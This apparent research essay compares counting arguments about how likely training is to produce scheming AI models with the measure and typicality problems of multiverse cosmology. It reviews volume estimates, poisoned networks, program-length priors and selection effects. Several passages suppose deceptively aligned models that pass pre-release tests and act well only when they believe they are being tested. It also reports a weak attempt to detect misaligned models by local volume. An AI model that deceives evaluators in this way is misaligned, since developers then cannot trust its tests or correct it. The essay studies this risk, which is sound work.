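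A stretched ball in a million dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half, has the same volume as a perfect ball of radius 3.16. But in almost every random direction, the distance from its center to its edge is about 1.41, so a volume estimate based on those distances is too small by a factor of about 10^350,000. The average over all possible samples is correct, but only because it includes some enormous samples that are too rare for anyone to ever draw.

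Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Adam, a common refinement of SGD, already stores information about which directions are flat. The adjusted sampling raised the estimates considerably in several cases. Higher estimates are better, because the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^100 is at most 1 in 10^100. So each estimate is in effect a lower bound, and nobody knows how far it is below the true value.

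This method gave the probability of 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) for Pythia 31M, which is about the chance of correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The probability dropped rapidly at the start of training and then fell steadily, as one would expect if the network was learning increasingly complicated behaviour.

### Poisoned networks have smaller regions

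Scherlis and Belrose compared two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one normally and poisoned the other, much as Huang and colleagues did, by also training it to do badly on a second set of images. The poisoned network had a smaller local volume, even when they measured the volume using only training images, on which the two networks behaved almost identically.

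For roughly the first 30,000 training steps, though, the poisoned network usually had the larger volume, probably because the extra task had slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the other network's at about the time its performance on new images became much worse.

Fan and colleagues found the same pattern on other image tasks, where adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to make the region noticeably smaller. They also trained some networks on all 60,000 images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and others on a small fraction of them, then measured all the regions using only the loss on the small fraction. But here the networks trained on more data had smaller regions, although they were much better at reading new digits. With more data, nearly all the regions shrank, but those of the worse networks shrank faster. So which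 kind of solution is larger depends on the training data as well as on the measure.

We can't infer from this how much of parameter space the bad solutions fill in total. If each bad region were 10^1000 times smaller than a good one but there were 10^2000 times as many bad regions, they would still fill more space. Fan and colleagues make a similar point about explaining generalization. A counting argument for schemers would also need the total volume, and local volume describes only one region at a time.

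EleutherAI also tested whether local volume could pick out models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, since a strategizing model might change more when noise is added to its weights. Local volume was a mediocre way to tell misaligned models from aligned ones, and the misaligned models changed slightly less on average. In another test, EleutherAI found that networks with similar local volumes could learn quite differently. The group has no plans to continue this research. These results count against using local volume as a detector, but they don't show how common schemers are.

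### What happens when the threshold changes

For Pythia, the difference in behaviour grows roughly as the square of the distance from the trained network. Making the similarity threshold 100 times stricter therefore makes every distance ten times shorter, which lowers the estimated probability by about 31 million orders of magnitude. If two networks of the same size both follow this rule, their probabilities fall by the same factor and the ratio between them stays the same.

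The image classifier followed nearly the same rule for thresholds between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats. At a threshold of 0.000001, a rounding error made the poisoned network's volume appear to collapse. The correction for flat directions also stopped working at very loose thresholds.

The threshold would matter more if some regions shrank faster than others, as A does compared with B. Researchers who study the related measure of complexity find volumes that shrink more slowly than this rule predicts. Scherlis and Belrose saw no such effect, and they suspect this is because they used KL divergence instead of the loss, or because the bell curve limits how much the flat directions can contribute.

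### How to compare absurdly small probabilities

Even a probability of 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) can be useful, because we would compare it with other probabilities, not wait for a random draw to produce a language model. Suppose one region has a probability of 10^-1000 and another has 10^-1003. If we learn that a draw landed in one of the two, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the first. These odds depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so we can subtract the exponents and ignore how small both numbers are.

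However, a 1% error in Pythia's exponent would change the probability by 3.6 million orders of magnitude. A comparison between two networks is unaffected if both have the same error, but the size of the error depends on the shape of the region. Scherlis and Belrose worry that a sophisticated correction could favour one network over another, so they also report the uncorrected estimates.

Fan and colleagues argue that errors don't matter when they are smaller than the differences between regions, as seems to be the case in their experiments. That is a reasonable defence for poisoned networks, but it probably wouldn't work for schemers if Carlsmith is right that a simpler goal would save them about 50 parameters at most. At one bit per parameter, that is a factor of 2^50, or about 15 orders of magnitude, while individual samples in these estimates vary by thousands or millions of orders of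 magnitude.

Another problem is that rescaling can change a network's local volume without changing the function it computes. For example, doubling a unit's 1,000 incoming weights and halving its 10 outgoing ones multiplies the region's ordinary volume by 2^990, or about 10^298. The factor would be different with the bell curve, but there is no reason to expect it to be 1.

### Weighting programs by their length

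People who count programs also need a cutoff, and they usually use the coin-flip weighting, which gives an n-bit program a weight of 2^−n.

We can do the same with the integers. We write each one in binary and add a zero at the front for every digit after the first, so that a reader can tell where the number ends. Then 1 is written 1, 2 is 010, 3 is 011 and 4 is 00100. The number 1 gets a weight of 1/2, the next two numbers get 1/8 each, the next four get 1/32 each, and so on. The weights add up to exactly 1, and the even numbers get

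1/8 + 2/32 + 4/128 + ... = 1/4

Under this coding, only a quarter of the integers are even. Swapping the codes for 1 and 2 raises that share to 5/8. Because there is no cutoff to move outward, the first few numbers always affect the result.

Any assignment of probabilities to an infinite list has to favour some items in this way. At most ten items can have a probability of 10% or more, and at most a thousand can have 0.1% or more. But these limits don't determine which items to favour.

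The order of programs by length depends on the programming language. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) gives the example of a computer that has printed ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language where "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction, the second program is shorter. Byrnes's example has the same weakness, because a language could have a one-letter word for helpfulness, and naming it as the goal would then take few letters.

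There is a limit to how much the language can matter. As *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* explains, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest program for any task by at most a fixed amount. This is because we can always put a translator in front of the old program. Suppose it takes c bits to translate from language X to language Y, and d bits to translate from Y to X. When we switch from X to Y, the shortest program for a task can get at most c bits longer or d bits shorter. If one task's program gets longer and another's gets shorter, the odds between them change by a factor of at most

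2^(c + d)

Even very short translators allow large changes in the odds. The programmer Justine (2022) describes a minimal language that can run its own programs using an interpreter of 170 bits. If translators were this short in both directions, the odds could still change by a factor of up to 2^340, or about 10^102, though two similar languages might differ by much less.

The bound helps the argument about the one-megabyte file much more than the argument about schemers. In the file example, programs with a general rule outnumbered programs with memorized answers by a factor of 2^3,992,000, so a change by a factor of 2^340 would not affect the conclusion. But the same change could easily reverse an advantage of 2^50 for schemers with simpler goals.

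Defenders of this weighting reply that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice is a problem only for short sequences of data, and that including existing scientific knowledge would make almost any sequence long. This works for predicting data because each new observation lowers the weight of the programs that predicted it wrongly. It doesn't help us choose between an honest model and a schemer that give the same answers throughout training. The data multiply both models' weights by the same factor, so the odds between them remain those set by the choice of language.

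Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that if we choose two languages first and then look at longer and longer sequences, the difference in program length per symbol shrinks towards zero. But if we choose the sequence first, we can make the difference "literally anything" by our choice of languages. Questions about schemers are closer to the second case, because people usually have the models in mind before anyone specifies a language.

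We could try to allow only natural languages, for instance by requiring a short translator into some standard language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. No computer can carry out the full calculation, and Neth shows that computable approximations based on different languages need not converge, even with unlimited data.

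### Weighting observers in the same way

Some people have proposed weighting observers in a multiverse by program length. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* describes the best-known version, which combines the "universal distribution" with the "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution gives every pattern of information a measure, the probability that a random program would produce it. This is roughly 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the pattern. The absolute self-selection assumption is that you should think of your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments. In UDASSA, moments with more measure are more likely to be drawn.

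Finney suspects that most of our measure comes from programs with two parts. The first part creates a universe like ours, and the second finds the observer in it. If the second part must pick out one of a million observers, it needs about 20 bits on average, so each observer gets about a millionth of the weight. In an endless universe, most observers need ever longer descriptions and get ever smaller weights, so the total stays finite.

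This would deal with the infinities in the measure problem without anyone having to decide what "at the same time" means across the multiverse. But someone near an easily described landmark would count for more than an identical person elsewhere, and which landmarks are easy to describe depends on the language used. Finney defines the measure relative to an arbitrary general-purpose computer and argues that the choice of computer changes the measure only by a constant factor. That factor could still change which of two observers you are more likely to be. He accepts that nobody can calculate the measure exactly, but thinks approximations are good enough for his purposes.

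### Computers store only finitely many numbers

One objection to treating the space of trained models as infinite is that a computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, so a network has only finitely many possible settings. A standard 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, the largest about 3.4 × 10^38. No weight can grow forever, and we could in principle count every setting without a cutoff.

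This is correct, and it removes the infinity. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studies one such finite case, binary networks. But we still have to choose how much weight each setting gets, just as we would still have to choose which galaxies to count in Linde and Noorbala's finite universe.

Giving every 32-bit setting the same weight may look neutral, but it isn't the same as giving equal volumes the same weight. These numbers are packed much more densely near zero. There are as many of them between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, and nearly half of them lie between −0.001 and 0.001. The three-weight example gives a different answer for each way of counting:

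| How we weight the settings | Which kind is larger |
|---|---|
| Equal volumes, from −1 to 1 | A, by 10 to 1 |
| Equal volumes, from −100 to 100 | B, by 10 to 1 |
| Bell curve with standard deviation 1 | A, by about 8 to 1 |
| Every 32-bit number equally | B, by about 2 to 1 |
| Equal volumes, over the whole range of 32-bit numbers | B, by about 3 × 10^37 to 1 |

All of these are finite. If the windows were centred on 1.5 instead of zero, counting every 32-bit number equally would make B more than 25 times as common as A.

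The same choice makes an enormous difference for a real network. Suppose we picked each of Pythia's 31 million weights at random, with every 32-bit pattern equally likely. The chance of matching the trained model exactly would be about 1 in 10^(300 million). That is about 60 million orders of magnitude higher than Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of the chance of landing anywhere in the region around the model. Their estimate may be much too low, and the bell curve it uses gives very little probability to weights far from zero.

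## Should we assume that we, or our models, are typical?

Suppose cosmologists agreed on a measure, and it gave 999 regions where some constant of nature is high for every region where it is low. They still couldn't predict which value we will observe, because both kinds of region exist and contain observers, and the theory doesn't specify which of those observers we are. To turn the count into a prediction, we have to assume that we are typical, as if drawn at random from the observers counted.

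Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, call probabilities about what the universe contains third-person, and probabilities about what we will observe first-person. They point out that a solution to the measure problem would supply only the third-person kind. Azhar (2016), in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, explains that we also have to decide which regions to count, for instance all those with observers or only those that match everything we have measured so far, and how typical of them we are. Different choices can lead to the same prediction. In simple models of dark matter, Azhar found that typicality with one choice of regions and atypicality with another could both lead to a single dominant kind of dark matter, so finding a single kind would not show which pair of assumptions was right.

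### The colour of your hat

Vilenkin (2011), in *The Principle of Mediocrity*, argues that we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence to the contrary. He defends this with a bet. You arrive at a meeting where the organizers have removed all the mirrors and put a white or black hat on every guest. About 80% of the people around you have white hats. To register, you must bet £100 on the colour of your own. If all the guests assume they are typical and bet on white, about 80% win, compared with about 50% if they decide they can't know and toss a coin.

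Repetition increases the advantage. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) calculates that if the same guests attend 20 such meetings and always bet on the majority colour, 99.7% of them come out ahead.

Vilenkin adds that a woman who notices that most of the women have black hats should bet on black. She would make the opposite bet if she treated herself as a typical guest rather than a typical woman, so we can't use the principle until we choose the reference class, the group from which we treat ourselves as drawn. Vilenkin advises narrowing the class as we learn more.

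### Humans and jovians

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, imagine two theories about the solar system, one in which intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere greatly outnumber humans and one in which Jupiter is empty. If the first theory puts 999 jovians there for every human, a random intelligent being has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being human under that theory and is certain to be human under the second. If we start with even odds and treat ourselves as a random draw, the fact that we are human makes the odds 1,000 to 1 that there are no jovians. Hartle and Srednicki find it absurd that we could conclude this without pointing a telescope at Jupiter.

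Hartle and Srednicki call the mistake the selection fallacy. The factor of 1 in 1,000 would be correct if somebody had picked one being at random from the whole solar system and found a human, but nobody did. They add that both of them are human, yet it would clearly be wrong to apply the factor twice for that reason. A theory can be right even if it makes us unusual, and they note that we are already known to be atypical of many classes, such as compact objects that weigh between 10 and 100 kilograms.

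*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) disputes their claim that no observations support our typicality. It suggests that you list your personal data, such as your country of birth, and compare them with the world's population. This is a fair test of whether you are a typical human. But there are no data about observers on other worlds, so the paper extends the result to them with a thought experiment.

Hartle and Srednicki replace typicality with the one thing we know for certain, that our data occur at least once somewhere. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, objects. He agrees that nobody selected us, and that a theory which makes us unusual could still be favored if it were plausible enough to begin with. But suppose one region contains an observer who sees result 1, and 999 regions each contain an observer who sees result 2. The probability that somebody sees result 1 is 1, and so is the probability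 that somebody sees result 2, so the two add up to 2. But we see only one result, so the probabilities for what we see have to add up to 1. Page calls this the normalization principle, and he would assign 0.001 to result 1 and 0.999 to result 2.

Page is surely right that we need such probabilities to test a theory. A large enough universe almost certainly contains our data somewhere, whatever its laws, so under Hartle and Srednicki's rule nearly all theories of very large universes would do equally well. Azhar and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook problem. One urn holds 2 white balls and 8 black ones, and another holds 8 white and 2 black. If you draw a white ball from an urn chosen at random, the standard answer is that it came from the first urn with probability 1/5. If you used only the fact that the urn contained a white ball, you would learn nothing about which urn it was,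 because both contain white balls.

But normalization doesn't determine how to divide the probability. Probabilities of 0.5 for each of Page's two results would also add up to 1. Page gets 0.001 and 0.999 by giving all thousand regions equal weight. He calls this assumption reasonable, and it is again an assumption of typicality.

Defenders of typicality have two main ways to deal with the jovians. Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), point to the self-indication assumption, which gives a theory with more observers a higher probability from the start. If the increase is proportional to the number of observers, it exactly cancels the penalty of 1,000 to 1. But any theory could then, oddly, become more credible by adding a colossal number of observers. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) describes a simpler reply, which is to compare ourselves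 only with observers who share our data. We already know that we aren't jovians, so their number doesn't affect what we should expect.

### Writing the assumption down

Srednicki and Hartle later proposed making the typicality assumption explicit. Suppose that everything we know, including all our records and memories, occurs at N places in the universe. A xerographic distribution (xerography is photocopying) gives each place A a probability ξ_A that we are the copy there. These probabilities add up to 1, and the chance that we will observe some result q is

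P(we observe q) = Σ_A ξ_A × P(q at A)

The theory gives P(q at A), the chance that the copy at A observes q. Suppose there are three copies, and only the one at the first place will see a flash tomorrow. If we weight the three places equally, our chance of seeing the flash is 1/3. If we put all the weight on the first place, our chance is 1, even though the theory and the number of copies are the same.

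Assuming we are typical means setting ξ_A = 1/N, so that we are equally likely to be any of the N exact copies of us. Srednicki and Hartle treat this as one hypothesis among others. They pair each theory with a xerographic distribution ξ, give the pair a prior probability, and update it on the evidence. The distribution can also cover a wider class than exact copies of us.

Their example is a universe that goes through N cycles, each either red or blue. The colour could stand for the temperature of the background radiation. Each cycle contains an observer with probability p, and we see red. If a theory makes N_R of the cycles red, and we are typical of all observers, the probability of what we see is

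(N_R / N) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that any observer exists at all. If we are instead typical only of observers who see red, the probability is

1 − (1 − p)^N_R

which is just the chance that at least one observer sees red. With 100 cycles and p = 1/2, two competing theories compare as follows.

| Assumption | All 100 cycles red | Only 10 cycles red |
|---|---|---|
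| We are typical of all observers | 1 | 0.1 |
| We are typical of those who see red | 1 | 0.999 |

Seeing red favours the all-red theory by 10 to 1 under the wide class, but is almost no evidence either way under the narrow one. The narrow class gives the same result as Hartle and Srednicki's earlier rule, which uses only the fact that our data exist.

### Testing theories and typicality together

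*Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (Azhar 2018) extended this model and compared many pairs of theories and typicality assumptions, all with equal prior probability. For any one theory, our data were most likely on the assumption that we are typical of everyone who shares those data. If everyone in that class sees red, we see red whichever member we are, so unequal weights within the class would make our data equally likely. The comparison therefore favours the narrow class, but Srednicki and Hartle, who found the same in their own model, remark that this result is trivial.

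When Azhar let the theory vary too, assuming typicality no longer always gave our data the highest probability. Suppose there are three cycles. If one is red and we are typical of those who see red, the probability of our data is p. If two are red and we are typical of all observers, it is (2/3) × [1 − (1 − p)^3]. The first pair of theory and typicality assumption gives the higher probability at p = 0.9 (0.90 versus 0.67), the second gives the higher probability at p = 0.5 (0.58 versus 0.50), and the two are equal at about p = 0.63. Azhar concluded that we should look for the best pair and infer from it how typical we are, instead of assuming typicality at the start.

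That seems reasonable as long as contrived xerographic distributions get low prior probabilities. If we may choose the distribution freely, we can rescue almost any theory. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo give the example of someone who wants a theory to predict a background temperature of 5 degrees, with everything else as we see it. In a large enough universe this will happen somewhere, and the right distribution places us there. They argue that such freedom would make science as we know it impossible, although Azhar had earlier called the principle of mediocrity questionable. Srednicki and Hartle could answer that a distribution invented to save one prediction deserves a tiny prior probability, just as a contrived theory does. But then equal weights will usually be favored, unless there is some independent reason to think we are special. Srednicki and Hartle believe Boltzmann brains give them such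 a reason, since a theory in which we are probably Boltzmann brains predicts nothing useful.

### The case for the narrowest class

Azhar and colleagues propose the Principle of Self-Locating Indifference, according to which you should make predictions as if your present moment were drawn at random from all the moments, in all the universes the theory allows, at which some observer believes exactly what you believe now. Limiting the draw to these moments uses all your information. It also means cosmologists don't have to decide whether Neanderthals count as observers like us.

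Suppose a theory gives a probability of 1/3 to a universe with one observer in your state of mind, who will have a heart attack within a day, and a probability of 2/3 to a universe with two such observers, one of whom will have a heart attack. In 300 universes drawn from the theory, about 100 such observers would live in universes of the first kind and 400 in universes of the second. About 300 of these 500 would have heart attacks, so your risk is 60%. Hartle and his collaborators would weight each universe only by its probability, however many such observers it contains, and the risk would then be 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or 67%.

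The main argument for the rule is that it maximizes the expected share of observers who reach correct conclusions, if the theory is right. Azhar and colleagues imagine many observers who measure the same quantity. Some assume they are atypical and that their readings tend to be 10% too high, so they adjust their values down, and most end up about 9% too low.

They also rewrite the story of the jovians so that nobody knows which kind they are. The "jovians" are now people with a hidden gene. Under one theory, 100 billion people have the gene and 100 million don't. Under the other, only the 100 million without it exist. You fall ill, take a drug that cures people with the gene and harms everyone else, and get worse. This result had a probability of 1 in 1,001 under the first theory and was certain under the second, so it is strong evidence that the gene doesn't exist. The argument from typicality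 is sensible in this case.

### Is there a correct probability of being someone?

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that no way of dividing probability among identical observers is rationally compelling. Suppose you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is. You are uncertain about where you are in time, but your estimate can reflect what you know about the biological processes that determined when you woke. Now suppose you learn that someone has made an exact duplicate of you, with all your memories, and you wonder whether you are the original. There are facts about how each of the two came to exist, but no process placed you in one rather than the other, so the probability has nothing to reflect. Adlam calls this second kind of uncertainty pure self-locating uncertainty.

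Bets don't help, because we first have to decide whose winnings matter. Adlam describes five copies of a person, numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, who spend a year in a coma and are each fed in proportion to their number. When they wake, each has to bet on her own number. If everyone's winnings matter equally, they should all bet on 1, since two of the five will win. But if they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, and their masses are proportional to their numbers, they should all bet on 10, since that copy counts for 10/18 of the total and the two with number 1 for only 2/18. The odds at which they bet express how much they care about each copy. Using the share of observers who reach correct conclusions raises a similar problem, because it assumes from the start that every observer counts equally.

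Adlam's distinction also weakens the most persuasive examples of typicality. Organizers hand out hats and parents pass on genes, so in both examples a process determines which hat or genes each person gets. That may be why assuming typicality seems so obviously right in these cases.

Azhar and colleagues give an example that is harder to dismiss. Five clones wake in rooms numbered in the order of their creation, and each also gets a second number from a random shuffle. Only the second number comes from a random process, but if all five bet that their number is 5, exactly one of them wins, whether the bet is on the room number or the shuffled one. After a hundred rounds of cloning, with the two records labelled only X and Y, the clones could not work out which one came from the shuffle, so it would be strange to trust probabilities for one record and not for the other. Still, the example shows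 only that equal weights are a sensible choice for clones who care equally about each other, which Adlam could accept. The drawback of Adlam's position is that if any division of probability among identical observers is allowed, much of the evidence that cosmologists hope to use for or against a multiverse becomes much weaker.

### Typical of which models?

A claim about the goals of a typical model that fits the training data also needs a reference class. By "typical", we could mean a random draw from all the parameter settings that fit the data, from all the possible outcomes of one training recipe, or from all the models ever trained.

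Whether a model's parameter setting is typical depends on how we weight the possible settings. Even with an agreed weighting, we would have to assume that training picks a setting as if by a random draw.

A training recipe determines the probability of each outcome. It specifies the network, the data, the rewards and the length of training, and leaves the starting values and the order of the batches to chance. If 5% of the possible random choices, weighted by their likelihood, produce schemers, then the next run has a 5% chance of producing one. A typical outcome of a recipe can be very different from a typical member of a larger set. In Belrose and Pope's example of addition, the trained network can add, although almost none of the functions that fit the training problems can.

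The class of all models ever trained is the easiest to picture but probably the least useful. Most of its members may well be small networks that are incapable of scheming, so we can infer little from their good behaviour about a much more capable model. Azhar and colleagues similarly remark that if we assumed we were typical of life on Earth, we would conclude that we are single-celled.

The delay effect from the model with A and B pockets also appears in this class. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 projects to build models of kind A and 100 to build models of kind B begin in the first year, and that both numbers double every year. A project of kind A produces its model within the year, and one of kind B takes two years longer. After ten years there are 102,300 finished models of kind A and 25,500 of kind B. The delay gives B only about a quarter of A's weight, even though the same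 number of projects of each kind begin every year. Someone who comes across a random finished model should give odds of about 4 to 1 that it is of kind A, while someone who hears that a random project has just begun should give even odds.

Unlike the bias in the multiverse, this one would slowly fade, because the number of AI projects can't double forever.

We would also have to decide whether to count models or their users. Garriga and Vilenkin imagine that half of all civilizations are large and half are small, and that each has one astronomer. An astronomer who doesn't know the size of her civilization should think it equally likely to be large or small, but an ordinary citizen should expect to live in a large one. Similarly, if one model has 99 million users and another has one million, a model picked at random is equally likely to be either, but a user picked at random has a 99% chance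 of using the first.

### One model from one process

A cosmologist who asks what we should expect to see is asking where we are among observers who all exist, whereas a developer about to train a model is asking which of many possible models will exist. Adlam's argument is about observers, but it seems to imply that the developer's question is easier, because a physical process determines its answer.

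The selection fallacy therefore doesn't arise for a training run. Hartle and Srednicki accept that we may calculate with a random selection when one has really taken place, and training does select one model, partly by chance. Page's dispute with them doesn't arise either. He points out that his method and theirs agree in ordinary laboratory experiments, where only one of the possible results actually occurs, as in a single training run. Adlam's doubts about pure self-location don't apply to a developer, because she doesn't need to ask which of several identical observers she is.

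The objection to equal probabilities still holds. Adlam explains why with the example of someone dropping a needle on a wooden floor. As with Bertrand's chords, the chance that the needle crosses a crack depends on what we treat as equally likely. Treating all angles as equally likely works well if the person drops the needle blindly, but badly if she aims at the cracks. The right choice depends on how she drops it, which we can't learn from a list of the ways it could land. Giving equal probability to every goal that fits the training data is likewise a guess about how training works. It looks like a poor guess, because developers aim for particular goals. Even if they aim badly, equal probabilities would be right only by luck.

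We still face a milder form of the reference class problem. Carlsmith's 25% estimate for scheming covers many training recipes, and a developer who knows her own recipe should use a narrower class. But she could narrow it too far by also fixing every random choice. Only one outcome would then be left (apart from small variations in the hardware), and she would have to run the training to find out what it was.

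Testing models before release changes the reference class again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the models from some recipe are schemers, that every schemer passes the developer's tests, and that only half of the honest models do. Out of 1,000 models, 50 schemers and 475 honest models would pass, which raises the share of schemers from 5% to nearly 10%. A typical released model therefore need not resemble a typical trained one.

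Pure self-location could still matter from the model's perspective. Developers run many copies of a trained model, and a copy in a test may receive exactly the same input as one doing real work. Both copies exist, and neither can tell which one it is. A schemer that behaves well only when it thinks it is probably in a test would have to assign odds to being in one. If Adlam is right, no particular odds are the rational ones, so developers could not predict the schemer's behavior by working out what a rational model ought to believe.

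## Does training supply the probabilities that cosmology lacks?

A developer can do something that no cosmologist can, which is to start the process again and see whether it ends differently. Once she has settled on a recipe, chance enters only through the starting weights, θ, and the random events of training, such as the order of the batches, s. If T(θ, s) is the model she ends up with, the probability that her recipe produces a model of kind K is

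P(K) = the probability, over random θ and s, that T(θ, s) belongs to K

A computer can generate all of these random numbers from one starting number, the seed. If the developer picks a seed at random from about 4.3 billion, P(K) is the share of seeds that lead to a model of kind K. The number of seeds is finite, and her random choice gives each seed equal weight. Cosmologists know of no similar random draw for pocket universes.

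Belrose made a similar point in the debate about counting schemers. In Belrose's view, a correct calculation would weight parameter settings by the actual distribution from which developers draw them. Belrose would not call this a counting argument, because it would not appeal to the principle of indifference, though this may only be a matter of terminology. Hubinger was also happy to count in parameter space, but thought nobody understood it well enough to do so. P(K) goes further than Belrose's calculation because it also accounts for what training does to each starting point.

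### Lakes and the land that drains into them

Nobody can run training from every starting point. An obvious shortcut is to ignore the path training takes and consider all the parameter settings that fit the training data. We would then measure what share of their volume belongs to kind K.

A model with a single weight shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the weight starts anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal probability, and the loss is low only in solution A, a window of width 1 around the value 2, and solution B, a window of width 0.1 around the value 6. The loss slopes so that training takes every start below 3 to A and every start above 3 to B. Training then ends in A 30% of the time and in B 70% of the time, although A is ten times as wide, because the probability of reaching a solution depends on the range of starting values that lead to it.

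The shortcut therefore works only if large solutions also tend to attract many starting points. We can't tell whether they do from Scherlis and Belrose's estimates, which are for random draws.

Researchers have tested the shortcut for one property, generalization, which is how well a network handles new examples. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalize well mainly because solutions that generalize well fill more of parameter space than solutions that don't. If so, a solution picked at random should generalize about as well as one found by training.

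### Guessing the weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, re-examined an experiment by Chiang and colleagues that had supported the hypothesis. In the method, called "guess and check", a program draws every weight at random and keeps the network only if it labels all the training images correctly. The networks it keeps are random draws from the volume of perfect solutions. In one test, the networks had to tell handwritten zeros from sevens using 16 training images, and Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 guessed networks with 2,000 trained by SGD.

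With starting weights drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiment, the trained and guessed networks did almost equally well on new images, averaging 83.6% and 82.8%. But Peleg and Hein found that starting weights this large made the network's outputs so large that the loss was already tiny once all 16 labels were right, and SGD hardly changed the network after that. With starting weights on the usual, smaller scale, SGD reached 96.3%.

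The guessed networks did no better at the smaller scale. Multiplying all the weights in one layer of such a network by a positive number doesn't change which label it picks, so the scale doesn't affect what a random solution is like. But it changed SGD's results by nearly 13 percentage points. P(K) can therefore change a lot while the volumes stay the same.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from guessed networks that already labelled every training image correctly. Further training still improved almost all of them on new images, so Peleg and Hein conclude that the best solutions fill only a small part of the volume. Volume did predict the effect of depth, though. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse and either harmed the trained ones or left them about the same.

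Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images for this comparison, and the method can't handle many more. A classifier that flips a coin for each image would label all 32 correctly about once in 4 billion tries.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They used algorithms from molecular simulation to estimate how much of parameter space has each combination of training loss and performance on new examples. In four tasks, the networks that filled the most volume at low training loss generally did better on new examples than those that SGD found. They added in the journal version (2026) that this advantage was larger in narrower networks and, in one example, disappeared when the network was wide enough.

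### Counting networks with two-valued weights

Pakman and colleagues (ICML 2026) noticed that the two groups had used very different amounts of data. They suspected that volume becomes a better guide as the training set grows, and tested this on networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1.

Their basic network has 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 possible settings, or about 10^22,866. To estimate how many of these settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics:

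1. The program keeps an estimate of how common each combination is, and begins by assuming that they are all equally common.
2. It flips a few randomly chosen weights and measures the two accuracies again.
3. If the new combination seems rarer than the old one, the program accepts the change. If the new one seems ten times as common, the program accepts the change with a probability of only 1/10.
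4. It then raises its estimate for the combination it is at, which makes it less likely to come back.
5. When it has visited all the combinations about equally often, it repeats the process with smaller corrections, until the corrections are negligible.

At that point the program avoids common combinations exactly enough to offset how common they are, so its estimates have the right proportions. The longest of these calculations took 645 hours.

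Among the settings that fit all the training images, nearly all have a test accuracy close to a single peak, which is what random sampling would give. For the basic network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the results below compare that peak with the test accuracy from SGD, which uses small batches, and from full gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step.

| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Full gradient descent |
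|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD's lead over random sampling shrinks from 27.4 points to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the earlier results are compatible, because SGD's contribution matters most when data are scarce and the shape of parameter space matters more as data accumulate.

This is a plausible reconciliation, but the trend is weaker than these figures suggest. Pakman and colleagues tested three networks on two sets of images. SGD's lead shrank in all six cases between 30 and 300 training images, but in three it grew slightly between 300 and 600. The trend also depends on how we measure training's advantage, which shrinks if we subtract the accuracies but grows if we divide the errors. Random sampling makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as full gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times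 as many with 600.

Pakman and colleagues say they did not set out to model large-scale training, and that their networks differ from ordinary ones, whose weights vary continuously. Their largest network has about 152,000 weights, and nobody knows whether the trend holds for networks with a trillion weights.

A bigger limitation for the question about goals is that all these experiments measure accuracy. A random solution and a trained one could misread the same number of digits but not the same ones. Even if volume predicted accuracy perfectly, we would still need separate evidence that it predicts goals.

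### A recipe for the multiverse

Cosmologists also want something like P(K), namely a theory that specifies how the multiverse begins and how likely each later step is. In Freivogel's view, either quantum gravity defines the ratio of two infinite counts or the ratio has no meaning. String theory ought to settle this, but he wrote in 2011 that the question was not yet tractable. Physicists had exact descriptions of some universes in which the cosmological constant is negative or zero, but none of a universe that inflates forever. One reason is that such a universe keeps producing pocket universes, which makes its distant future far more complicated.

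Friedrich, Hebecker and Westphal (2024), in *End-of-the-World Branes and Inflationary Predictions for Rocky and Swampy Landscapes*, developed a proposal based on assumptions about quantum gravity. They assume that a universe with a positive cosmological constant is a finite quantum system, so that regions beyond an observer's horizon don't count as additional places. Universes appear out of nothing at certain rates and turn into other kinds at other rates. The probability p_i of finding kind i follows from a balance between what comes in and what goes out:

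J_i + (arrivals from other kinds) = p_i × (rate of leaving kind i)

where J_i is the rate at which universes of kind i appear out of nothing.

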